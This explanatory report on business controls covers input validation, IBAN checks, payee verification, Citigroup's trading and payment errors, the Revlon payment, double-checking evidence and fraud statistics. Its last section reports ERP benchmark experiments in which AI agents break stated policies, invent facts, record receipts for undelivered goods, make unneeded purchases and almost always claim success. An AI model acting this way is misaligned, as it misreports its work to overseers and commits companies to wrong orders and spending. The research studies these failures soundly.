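These differences depend partly on what the company sells. A wholesaler of software licenses or prepaid phone credit has no physical shipment to hold back. If a program enters the orders and the system emails the codes, a customer could go far past its limit before anyone in the credit department opens the list. The wholesaler therefore needs a check that stops the order automatically.

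## Field validation and warnings in two Citigroup input errors

Field validation is simpler than credit checks and three-way matches, which compare a transaction with other records. When a user types or saves a value, the software tests that one entry and rejects or questions it if it looks wrong. For each usual kind of check on an invoice for 200 tires, the table shows an entry the check would reject and a wrong entry it would accept.

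| Check | Refuses | Accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Required field | A blank reference number | An invented reference number |
| Format | "Two hundred" as the quantity | 2,000 as the quantity |
| Range, here 1 to 5,000 | A quantity of −200 or 2 million | 2,000 as the quantity |
| Lookup against master records | A supplier number that does not exist | Another supplier's number |
| Check digits | A mistyped bank account number | A correctly typed number for the wrong account |

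A required field only ensures that the user enters something. Multnomah County's staff, for example, made up reference numbers. A range check works only if the range is well chosen, and some fields have no range, such as the date setting that could disable Business ByDesign's duplicate check.

Software can also compare two fields. The payments company Circle, for example, checks that the country code in an account number matches the country the user entered for the bank.

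### The check digits in a bank account number

An IBAN (international bank account number) starts with a two-letter country code and two check digits, followed by the domestic account details. The check digits depend on all the other characters, so software can detect a typing error by repeating a calculation. Alpha Bank's *IBAN account number format*, a guide from a Greek bank, uses the sample number GR1601101250000000012300695:

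1. Move the first four characters to the end, which gives 01101250000000012300695GR16.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. G becomes 16 and R becomes 27, which gives 01101250000000012300695162716.
3. Divide by 97. The IBAN passes if the remainder is 1, as it is here.

If a clerk types 6 instead of 5 as the last digit of the IBAN, the remainder is 28 and the number fails the check. Rosetta Code's *IBAN*, a page of programming solutions, gives a British sample that passes when it ends in 32 but fails if the ending is changed to 33.

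The check catches any error in a single digit. Changing one digit by d changes the long number by d × 10^k, where k is the number of digits after that digit. Because 97 is a prime number that divides neither d nor any power of ten, the remainder must change. Similar arithmetic shows that it also catches two neighboring digits typed in the wrong order.

Two wrong digits can cancel out, though. If the Greek number ended in 792 instead of 695, the account number would be 97 higher and the remainder would still be 1. A random number passes about once in 97 tries. The calculation also does not test the format. The IBAN routine in Apache Commons, a library of free code, is documented as testing only the check digits, so programmers need to check the length separately.

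Check digits also say nothing about who owns the account. If a clerk copies a fraudster's IBAN accurately from an email, it passes.

### Checking the payee's name

European banks used to rely on the account number alone, with no duty to check the payee's name. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires payment providers to offer a free name check for transfers in euros. Providers in the euro area have had to comply since October 9, 2025, and those in other member states have until July 9, 2027.

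Verification of Payee runs after the payer enters the payee's details and before the payer can authorize the transfer. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name matches the account number. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible results: match, close match, no match, and verification not possible. For a close match, the payer sees the name on the account. For no match, the payer's bank must warn that the money might go to an account the intended payee does not hold.

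Under Article 5c, this check can warn the payer but must not prevent them from authorizing the transfer. Finance Finland, which represents the country's financial companies, notes in *Online credit transfers will change on 9 October* that customers sometimes know a business by its marketing name and not its registered name, so a block would stop many legitimate payments. It advises payers to ask the business that sent the invoice, but this is safe only if they use contact details they already had.

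A payer who ignores the warning may lose the money, because a bank that performed the check correctly is not liable if the payer gave the wrong account number. If the bank failed to perform the check and the money went to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the payer.

Businesses that submit many payments as one package can opt out of the check. Companies often pay their suppliers this way, so opting out could remove the check from most of a company's supplier payments.

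The name check might not have stopped the fraud against Google and Facebook, because the fraudster's company had the same name as their real supplier. A tax or registration number would have distinguished the fraudster's company from the supplier. The regulation provides for checks against such numbers, but only where the payer's bank lets customers enter them and the payee's bank has them on file.

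### A $58 million order entered as $444 billion

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen let traders enter the size of a basket (a group of shares traded together) either as an amount of money or as a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. A format check would not have caught the error, since 58 million is a valid entry in both fields.

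Two UK regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. Each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next.

The trader checked the total before continuing. One field normally displayed the basket's value, which the software calculated by multiplying the units by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader saw the 58 million they expected. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct total, but the trader did not check them. A rule that a price must be above zero would have exposed the missing data.

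A pop-up window then listed 711 messages. Sixty-five were hard blocks, and the other 646 were warnings the trader could override. The window displayed 18 lines at a time, so the full list filled 40 screens. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the warnings with one click, without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price it showed only that the system could not find the total.

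The trader overrode the warnings. A final box gave the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system did not accept orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended orders during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
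| Orders stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks cancelled any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The trading system rejected seven more orders because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday. It then began selling the rest in small pieces scheduled over the whole day, and its automatic controls suspended most of the orders along the way. Spreading out the sales probably limited the damage more than any warning did.

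The trader saw an unexpected position on another screen at 9:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, and cancelled it at 9:10. Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the start of the sale, an index of European shares was just over 4 percent below its previous close.

The monitoring staff did not find the error. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

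The FCA fined the company £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines include a 30 percent reduction for settling.

### Why the warnings did not work

In November 2020, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a trader on this desk closed a pop-up that warned about price limits on an order. The warning was correct, since a software change had applied the limits by mistake, and Citigroup suffered a minor loss. The trader indicated that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

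People learn to ignore a warning when most of the orders that trigger it are correct. Suppose a desk enters 10,000 orders a year, five of them serious mistakes, and a warning appears on all five and on 500 correct orders. Only about one warning in 100 then indicates a mistake, so a trader who stops to read every warning will nearly always find nothing to fix.

Citigroup could have discovered this by counting overrides. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody in the region was reviewing whether traders' overrides were appropriate, including those in the system the trader later used. If traders override nearly every warning of a particular kind, the company should change the threshold or remove the warning. It should also sample the overrides to find out whether anyone is reading the warnings.

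The notices do not report how often the warnings worked. A trader who reads one and corrects the order causes no loss for a regulator to investigate. The FCA's criticism of the pop-up's design applies whatever the success rate. It objected that the window mixed hard blocks and warnings of every kind in one list, and that traders could dismiss them without reading them. A window that showed the total value first and asked the trader to retype it would have been harder to click through.

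### $280 entered as $81 trillion

Citigroup made another input error in April 2024, when it credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Gandel and Franklin, 2025, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*).

The error began in mid-March, when a filter for possible sanctions violations stopped four payments, totaling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in its system. Technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but did not. Gandel and Franklin do not explain how this produced $81 trillion; 280 followed by 15 zeros would be much larger.

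A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error. Citigroup processed the payment at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after it posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later.

No money left the bank. Citigroup told Fortune that it could not have made a payment of this size and that its preventive controls would have stopped any funds from leaving (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). This is plausible, because the amount was about 540 times the bank's market value of roughly $150 billion. But the bank could have paid a smaller amount such as $2.8 million by mistake, and an error of that size might not have stood out in the account balances.

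Citigroup recorded ten "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin saw. In a near miss, a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. Former regulators and bank risk managers told them that near misses of this size were unusual in US banking, but banks do not have to report them, so there are no public figures for comparison. Citigroup did lose funds in 2020, when it mistakenly sent about $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon.

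An upper limit on the amount field would have caught the $81 trillion entry. Comparing the new entry with the four original payments would have been better, because it would also have caught a smaller error, such as $2,800. The pre-filled zeros made the error easier to miss. If the field had been blank, the employee would have had to type the whole amount. A required-field check cannot detect that someone has left an existing value in place. The price of −1 on the London trader's screen was also a default value that hid missing information.

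### Choosing the threshold

A hard block can stop a very large error even when its limit is far above the size of the intended order. The London trader meant to sell $58 million of shares, an average of about $166,000 per stock, while the hard block on each stock was set at $2 billion, about 12,000 times as much. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and its 2022 limit of $4 billion was 69 times the intended order but less than a hundredth of the mistaken one. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the entire basket.

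Eleven days after the error, Citigroup added a $4 billion block in London and cut the limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million. A basket ten times the intended size would have totaled $580 million and still passed the new total limit. The warning at $100 million would appear for a basket of that size, but it helps only if traders read it.

A limit can also adjust to each stock. A fixed sum high enough for the most heavily traded stock is far too high for most others. Citigroup had a hard block on orders above 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading, but it applied only to orders that went to the market without passing through the trading algorithms. The FCA found that the block would have stopped every order in the mistaken basket if it had applied to them.

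Tight thresholds can also cause losses. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares of one company at the day's closing price, to move a position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, in time. They noticed only after the market closed that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The purchase pushed up the price with no sale to offset it, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The order was legitimate, and the loss came from the hurried attempt to get around the limit. Citigroup later changed its software to keep orders within each exchange's limits.

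Companies also loosen thresholds for good reasons and then forget to review them. Citigroup's trading system suspended an order if the share price moved more than a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Staff raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error. At 5 percent, the system would have suspended more of the mistaken orders. An expiry date on the temporary setting would have forced someone to decide whether to keep it.

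Citigroup's traders could also change some of the limits on their own trading. In a system that quotes prices to clients, they changed the limit on trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval the bank required. Of those changes, 31 raised the limit. The traders did not know they needed approval.

Removing an apparently redundant check can be just as risky. In January 2021 Citigroup's programmers switched off some checks that another system already performed. A bug also disabled the check for duplicate orders, and in May the system generated more than a million orders for one stock before staff stopped it. Because that check was disabled, the monitoring teams received no alert.

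It is sometimes better to run a check at a different time. Before the new EU rules, banks often screened every transfer against sanctions lists. According to the EU, the large majority of flagged transfers turned out to be harmless. Instant transfers must arrive within ten seconds, so banks had no time to investigate the flagged ones and rejected them. For instant transfers in euros, banks must now check their own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and they may no longer repeat that check on each payment.

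## Human approval in Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment

In August 2020, three people at Citibank, Citigroup's main banking unit, failed to stop a mistaken payment. Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million of interest to Revlon's lenders but sent them about $900 million, enough to repay the whole loan. An official whose job was to check the $81 trillion entry in 2024 also missed the error, but no money left the bank in that case. The fullest account of the Revlon payment is Judge Jesse Furman's opinion of February 2021, written after a trial in the federal district court in Manhattan.

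### One setting out of three

Citibank was the loan's administrative agent, so it collected money from Revlon and passed it on to the lenders. On August 11, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for part of a new one, and Citibank had to pay out the interest owed up to that date. Its loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to settle with a few lenders and keep the loan running for the others. The easiest method was to enter the transaction as a full repayment by Revlon, which made the software pay interest to every lender. Staff had to redirect the principal (the sum borrowed) to an internal Citibank "wash account" so that only the interest left the bank.

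Redirecting the principal required setting three override fields, labeled "front", "fund" and "principal". Citibank's manual told staff to tick all three and enter the wash account in each. The employee who entered the payment filled in only "principal", so the software sent the principal to the lenders.

Citibank required three people for such a payment. One entered it, a second checked the entry, and a third gave final approval. The first two worked for Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that filling in the "principal" field was enough to send the principal to an internal account, and the screen seemed to confirm it. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's commentary on the case, *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, the entry clearly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account. The manager approved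 the payment with a note that the principal was going to the wash account.

The checker and the manager looked for the setting they thought mattered and found it before approving the entry. Reading the same screen more carefully would have helped only if one of them had known what the two empty fields did.

Flexcube then displayed a warning that money was about to leave the bank and asked whether to continue. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the same message would have appeared if all three fields had been right, so it gave the staff no reason to stop. It was less informative than the warnings shown to the London trader in 2022, because it did not state the amount and the staff could not tell from it whether $7.8 million or $900 million was going out.

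A rule against paying lenders more than the borrower owes would have let the payment through as well. Lincoln Daily News reported that the lenders who kept the money argued they had received exactly what Revlon owed them. A useful rule would have compared the outgoing total with the interest due that day, because the total was about 115 times that amount.

Staff noticed the error the next day, and Citibank asked for the money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others refused to return more than $500 million. Judge Furman ruled that they could keep it, under a New York doctrine that protects creditors who receive money they are owed without knowing that it came by mistake. In September 2022 the Second Circuit appeals court threw out that judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), because the loan was not due for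 another three years when Citibank made the payment.

### Why three approvals were not three independent checks

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If they miss errors for the same reason, as they did at Citibank, they miss the same errors, and the chance stays at 10 percent.

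Most approval procedures probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Let q be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and let b be the part of those misses that comes from a cause common to everyone, such as a misread manual. The other misses are independent. The chance that n reviewers all miss an error is then

P = bq + (1 − bq) × rⁿ, where r = (1 − b)q / (1 − bq)

The first term is the chance of a shared misunderstanding, and adding reviewers does not reduce it. The second is the chance that there is no such misunderstanding and everyone slips separately. With q at 10 percent, the results are:

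| Reviewers | No shared causes (b = 0) | A tenth of misses shared (b = 0.1) | All misses shared (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 10% |

Even if only a tenth of the misses have a common cause, three reviewers let through about ten times as many errors as they would if all their misses were independent, and a fourth reviewer catches almost none of the errors that remain. A company would do better to look for the common cause than to add another reviewer.

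The three people at Citibank had the same wrong belief about the software and judged the same entry. The checker and the manager also knew what the entry was meant to do before they looked at it, and people more easily see what they expect. A reviewer working from different information would have had a better chance of catching the error. For example, someone could have compared the $7.8 million interest calculation with the total about to leave the bank, without knowing anything about override fields.

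The reviewer could also enter the payment a second time from the original instructions, without seeing the first entry, and let the software compare the two. This catches typing errors, because two people rarely make the same one. It would not have caught the Revlon error if both people had believed that setting one field was enough.

Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, cited the payment as an example of manual processes that need automating, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. A proper software function for settling with some of the lenders would have removed the workaround and its three fields, but whoever wrote it would still have had to understand where the principal goes.

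Fraud can also get past several reviewers if they collude. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, the median loss was $55,000 when one person committed the fraud and $324,000 when three or more did. Some of the difference may arise because large schemes need more people, but it is also consistent with approvals protecting a company less when the approvers collude.

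### What hospitals have learned about double checking

Hospitals have studied second checks more closely than accounts departments have, because many require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient. The evidence that the second check works is weak.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. The second nurse seems to have prevented about 29 percent of the errors. If she had caught 90 percent of them, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3. At the measured difference, a hospital needs almost 1,200 second checks to prevent one error, and the researchers questioned whether such a small effect mattered to patients.

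The 29 percent combines the second person's ability to spot errors with any drop in care by the first, since a nurse who knows that a colleague will check may make more errors. That combined effect is what matters to a hospital or bank deciding whether to require a second check. If Citibank's checker and manager had each stopped 29 percent of the errors that reached them, a 10 percent error rate would have fallen to about 5 percent, which is 50 times the rate under independence. The hospital figure may not apply to bank payments, but it is a better starting point than assuming that the second person is as good as the first and fully independent.

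A hospital in Victoria, Australia, tried the reverse and let one registered nurse check drugs that had previously needed two people. The review *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports four administration errors over seven months of single checking, against five in the same months of the previous year. These numbers are too small to show which method is safer. They also came from incident reports, which left out errors that went unnoticed or unreported.

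*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review of comparative studies that found too little evidence that double checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies had not defined independent double checking or measured whether the nurses did it, so the weak results may reflect badly performed checks as much as a flaw in the idea. The intensive care study associated double checking with a 30 percent lower risk of omitted doses, but the comparison was not controlled, and staff may check some prescriptions more readily than others.

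Many recorded checks are probably incomplete. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Only 48 percent checked the dose, which was the item checked most often. They found or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards planted in the room, so they were attentive enough but mostly skipped the formal procedure.

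*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, distinguishes independent verification from "primed" confirmation, in which one nurse tells the other what to expect. Both kinds of check leave the same signature in the record. The review lists barriers to double-checking, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, and a feeling that the check is unnecessary. An accounts manager with 60 requests waiting at the end of the month faces most of these barriers too.

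Auditors have to test manual controls by sampling, and a sample of approvals will show two signatures whether or not the second check was independent. A company can test for independence, for example by adding a few deliberately wrong requests to the queue and counting how many the approvers reject. It must be able to stop those requests before they turn into payments.

### What manual review can do that fixed rules cannot

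The Revlon payment was an unusual transaction that the software did not handle directly. Companies have good reason to give such work to people, because a fixed rule can test only the conditions somebody thought to write down. A manager who sees a request for 200 tires can ask why a factory with ten trucks needs them, which a three-way match does not check. The companies that allegedly paid for cleaning fluid they had never ordered needed one person to ask who had requested it.

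People can also notice a pattern that nobody has described in advance. A clerk might see that one supplier's invoices are always just under the approval limit, or that a buyer becomes nervous when a colleague offers to cover the account. A programmer can then write a rule to find similar invoices, but it is much harder to write one that detects the buyer's nervousness.

Some legitimate transactions also break the rules. If a pump fails on a Sunday and water is flooding the factory, the right decision may be to buy a new one at twice the usual price without a purchase order. A strict match would hold the invoice, but a manager who has seen the flooded floor can approve it on Monday.

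ACFE's survey gives some idea of how often people find fraud. It covers 2,402 cases of occupational fraud (fraud by people against the organization they work for) that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 percent of the cases, internal audit 15 percent and management review 13 percent. Automated monitoring of transactions or data exposed about 3 percent. More than half of the tips came from employees, 21 percent from customers and 11 percent from suppliers.

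Tips and approvals both depend on a person's ability to see that something is wrong without a rule that defines it. A tip is not a control in the same sense, though, since nobody assigns a customer to review a company's invoices. Companies can make tips more likely by giving people a way to report. The median loss was $100,000 at organizations with a formal reporting mechanism and $150,000 at those without one.

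The 3 percent figure understates how much fraud automated controls stop. When a three-way match blocks a false invoice, the attempt usually ends there, and no examiner investigates it. ACFE's cases are the frauds that got past whatever controls the organization had. For the same reason, they provide little evidence of how much fraud manual approvals prevent.

Frauds caught by automated monitoring had lasted a median of 7 months before detection, compared with 12 months for those found by management review. Automated monitoring may be quicker because it runs continuously, or because it suits frauds that leave an obvious trace in the data.

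The survey also underrepresents small frauds, because ACFE asked its certified examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated in the period. ACFE could use only 2,402 of the 10,276 responses it received. A case qualified only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible, which excludes unsolved cases. The examiners were not a random sample. Internal auditors made up 22 percent of them and may see more of the cases that internal audit discovers.

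Organizations with management review had a median fraud loss of $84,000, compared with $186,000 for those without it, the largest difference among the 18 controls ACFE examined. The difference for proactive data monitoring was nearly as large, at $70,000 compared with $150,000. ACFE did not adjust for other controls, and organizations that have one of these controls probably have several others, so the comparison cannot show how much either control reduced losses by itself. About 71 percent of the organizations had management review when the fraud took place.

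Reviewers also need time. A manager who spends three minutes on each of 4,000 purchase requests a year uses 200 hours and can do little more than glance at each one. If a fixed rule approved 3,600 routine requests, such as repeat orders at contract prices and within budget, the manager could spend half an hour on each of the other 400 in the same 200 hours. The manager should still read a random sample of the requests the rule approves, since a dishonest buyer could learn to make a purchase look routine.

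## AI agents doing purchasing and production work in Odoo

In 2026, Agentic Labs, a company that works on AI agents, published two experiments in which agents did the work of buyers and production planners. Both used Odoo 19, an open-source ERP system. No person reviewed the agents' entries, so the results show which mistakes the software stopped by itself.

### Twenty scenarios

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (April 2026), Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran invented a company and entered its products, vendors, price lists and delivery times in Odoo. They gave an agent login details, short examples of five kinds of Odoo record, and a tool for writing and running its own scripts. It had no full manual, so it had to learn the system by querying it. They ran the agent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

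In one scenario, a customer wants 40 chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another wants 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The agent has to allocate stock and arrange production at the lowest cost, without raising the list price, and keep a gross margin (the share of the selling price left after costs) of at least 25 percent. Both budgets allow up to $300 a chair, and at that price each chair can cost the company at most $225.

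After each run, a separate program compared the database with the correct result. It scored whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, linked related records and followed the company's policies.

The agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80 percent on the first ten scenarios, which were easy. It created orders for one or two customers, chose the cheapest vendor and issued invoices. The researchers then raised the difficulty to five or more decisions and five or more constraints. At first the agent's plans still worked but cost more than necessary, and on the hardest scenarios they broke the constraints. GPT-5 planned at least as well as Claude but made more mistakes calling Odoo's API and scored lower overall.

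One policy allowed orders only from American vendors. Odoo has a country field for each vendor, but the agent wrote a script that treated a vendor as American if its name contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". A Canadian firm called Northern Tools would have passed. The agent in effect wrote its own automated control, and nobody tested it before the agent used it to choose the vendors.

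In other runs the agent ignored rules altogether. It split up an employee's vacation although the policy required consecutive days. In some purchasing scenarios it read the margin and delivery-time rules correctly from Odoo and then left them out of its plan. It also invented facts when it had to scrap water-damaged circuit boards. It assumed they were in a fridge, searched for a fridge location that did not exist, and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.

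The agent almost always reported success, whether or not the work was right. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback from Odoo. Odoo rejected malformed entries and wrong field names with an error message, so the agent could correct them. It did not flag a plan that broke company policy, because the software accepts an order to a foreign vendor as valid.

The agent received these policies as text in its instructions, but Odoo itself could enforce at least some of them. For example, a programmer could make it refuse a purchase order whose vendor has a foreign country code. The researchers also suggest that training on code, where a test clearly passes or fails, teaches models to consider a task finished once their script runs. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

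### How ERP-Bench sets and grades a task

In May, Rana and Ivanov (2026) introduced a larger test called ERP-Bench in *Anchor*. Ten freelancers with at least five years of ERP experience helped them describe 29 kinds of purchasing and manufacturing work. A program then varied the quantities, prices and deadlines to produce 300 tasks.

In one of the easiest tasks, four customers order a total of 32 sound panels at $442.85 each, due in six to eight days. The warehouse has 27. The margin on newly bought panels must be at least 28.7 percent, and the vendors make four offers:

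| Offer | Arrives in | Order size | Unit price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express Air | 3 days | 3 to 31 | $380.63 | Margin of only 14% |
| Priority Shuttle | 6 days | 11 to 31 | $278.72 | Meets every rule |
| Scheduled Freight | 12 days | 9 to 16 | $253.30 | Too late |
| Bulk Container | 18 days | 18 to 31 | $143.53 | Too late |

The company is five panels short. Buying five by Express Air would cost $1,903 but break the margin rule, so the agent has to buy at least 11 by Priority Shuttle for $3,066. It must also create and confirm the four sales orders, set their delivery dates, and write on the purchase order which sales orders it supplies.

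For each task, a solver (a program that searches for the best plan within a set of constraints) calculated the best possible result. The instruction and the grading program came from the same specification, so the grader is less likely to check something the agent was never asked to do.

The grader checks only the final records in Odoo, not how the agent produced them, with an average of 84 checks per task. Of the 100 points, 25 are for meeting the constraints, 60 for the quality of the plan, and 15 for correct links between records. An agent that breaks any constraint can earn only part of those 25 points. The grader gave full marks on all 300 tasks when the researchers entered the solver's plans, and zero on all of them when they did nothing.

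The grader could still be wrong about the business, because an error in the shared specification would appear in both the instruction and the grading.

### Results by model and way of operating

The researchers tested five models in three ways. Some agents wrote scripts that called Odoo's API. Others used the normal web screens through a browser tool that gave them each page as structured text. A third group saw only screenshots and worked with a simulated mouse and keyboard. Each combination had five attempts at every task, with an hour for each.

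| Way of operating | Model | Met every constraint | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 36.5% |
| Scripts | GLM-5.1 | 45.7% | 30.6% |
| Scripts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| Scripts | Kimi K2.5 | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Browser | Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.1% | 27.3% |
| Browser | GPT-5.5 | 12.7% | 9.5% |
| Browser | GLM-5.1 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Browser | Kimi K2.5 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
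| Screenshots | Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.0% | 22.3% |
| Screenshots | GPT-5.5 | 9.5% | 7.7% |

Across these ten combinations, agents met every constraint in 25.9 percent of trials and reached the best solution in 17.4 percent. These averages count weak and strong combinations equally, so they understate what a company could get by choosing a strong one. GPT-5.5 writing scripts scored more than twice the average. The averages exclude two further combinations, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5V-Turbo working from screenshots, which the researchers stopped after more than 500 trials each because none had solved a task.

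Requiring an agent to pass every check is a strict standard. If an agent had 80 independent checks and passed each one 99 percent of the time, it would pass them all in only 45 percent of trials. Real errors are not independent, since one late delivery can cause several checks to fail, but an agent with a low score may still get most of the details right. Passing the other checks does not make up for a late order from the customer's point of view.

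Agents did much worse on harder tasks. Counting all trials, including those from the two abandoned combinations, they met all constraints in 41.5 percent of attempts at easy tasks, 25.1 percent at medium ones and 11.4 percent at hard ones. The share of attempts with perfect scores fell from 34.5 percent on easy tasks to 15.5 percent on medium ones and 6.6 percent on hard ones.

Agents that kept to the constraints usually planned well, averaging 93.4 out of 100 for plan quality. The main problem was therefore that agents broke the constraints, the kind of error automated controls are meant to prevent.

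Working in the browser instead of writing scripts hurt some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.7 did nearly as well in the browser, while GPT-5.5 fell from 59.2 to 12.7 percent. Technical failures explain some of that drop, since 156 of GPT-5.5's 1,500 browser runs ended in an error. Claude's cost per task also rose from $5.37 with scripts to $76.88 in the browser. These differences give companies a reason to connect agents through an API, although a check that applies to Odoo's screens may not cover the API.

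### Deliveries that had not arrived and orders nobody needed

Among the agents that wrote scripts, 69 percent of failed trials involved a timing error, such as scheduling production before the components could arrive. In one of these trials, GLM-5.1 had to build 64 units. It ordered the components and immediately recorded them as received so that it could process the production orders. Odoo accepted the receipts even though the suppliers could not have delivered the components yet.

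Nothing in the record of the run suggests that the agent was attempting fraud. The next step needed parts in stock, and recording a receipt added them to the stock count in Odoo. Even so, a three-way match would have accepted the suppliers' invoices for parts that had not arrived. Removing the agent's permission to record receipts would have prevented this, and the agent would have had to wait for a warehouse clerk to record them.

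In another trial, GPT-5.5 worked in the browser and noted that a vendor would deliver too late. It entered an order with that vendor anyway, for 84 units at $2,103.88 each, or about $177,000. A rule comparing the vendor's delivery time with the customer's deadline would have caught the error.

Such a rule would not have caught a third error. GPT-5.5, working from screenshots, had one customer order to fill and enough stock to fill it. It considered buying 19 units at $865.41 each, wrote that this was "not strictly necessary", and still created a purchase order. Its final message listed the purchase as part of the finished work. A manager who had to approve the purchase might have asked why the company needed the goods.

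### Which rules Odoo enforced

Rana and Ivanov do not list Odoo's own checks, but the failed trials are partial evidence of what Odoo enforces. If Odoo saved an order that broke a rule, the rule was not a hard block on that route.

| Rule | Where the agent could find it | What Odoo did with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Use valid field names and formats | Odoo's error messages | Rejected the entry |
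| Buy only from American vendors | Instructions | Did not flag it |
| Keep the required margin on new purchases | Instructions | Saved the order |
| Order at least the vendor's minimum | Vendor's price list in Odoo | Saved the order |
| Use the vendor's listed price | Vendor's price list in Odoo | Saved the order |
| Allow for the vendor's delivery time | Vendor's price list in Odoo | Saved the order |

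In the last three rows, Odoo stored the figure needed for a check but did not enforce it as a limit, at least in the researchers' setup. An auditor who saw a minimum quantity on the vendor's record could easily assume that the software enforced it.

The price field is the most troubling of these, because most tasks ask the agent to spend as little as possible and the agent can type any price it likes. The researchers anticipated this, so their grader calculates spending from the vendor's price list and fails any order whose price differs from it. In a company without such a grader, the three-way match would probably catch a price typed too low, but not one typed too high.

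ERP-Bench also puts some policies in internal notes, which are comments on the records of vendors, customers and products. Odoo stores a note as text and does not act on it, so the policy affects an order only if the agent opens the record, reads the note and remembers it.

In 34 tasks, the agent has to manufacture a product instead of buying it. Company policy forbids buying the finished product in 11 of these tasks, the product's settings in Odoo include no purchasing route in another 11, and no vendor is available in the remaining 12. Comparing the first two groups would come close to comparing a written rule with a system setting, but the published averages do not separate the groups, so they do not show whether agents broke the written policy more often.

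Software can also change an entry that breaks a limit. *ERPBench* (2026), an unrelated test with a nearly identical name, has agents run a simulated cereal manufacturer. When a decision is infeasible, for example because the company lacks the cash or capacity, the simulator repairs the entry or cuts it to what is possible. This keeps the simulation running, but a buyer whose order for 10,000 boxes was cut to 6,000 would need to know.

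### What the two experiments leave out

Neither experiment tested invoice matching, credit limits or payment. ERP-Bench agents invoice customers but do not process suppliers' invoices, so the results do not show whether an agent would change a receipt or split an order to get past a block.

ERP-Bench also excludes tasks in which an agent would refer a question to a person, and its instructions are more explicit than many real requests, as the researchers acknowledge. An agent in a company might do better if it could ask a buyer about a doubtful vendor, or worse if nobody had written down the margin rule.

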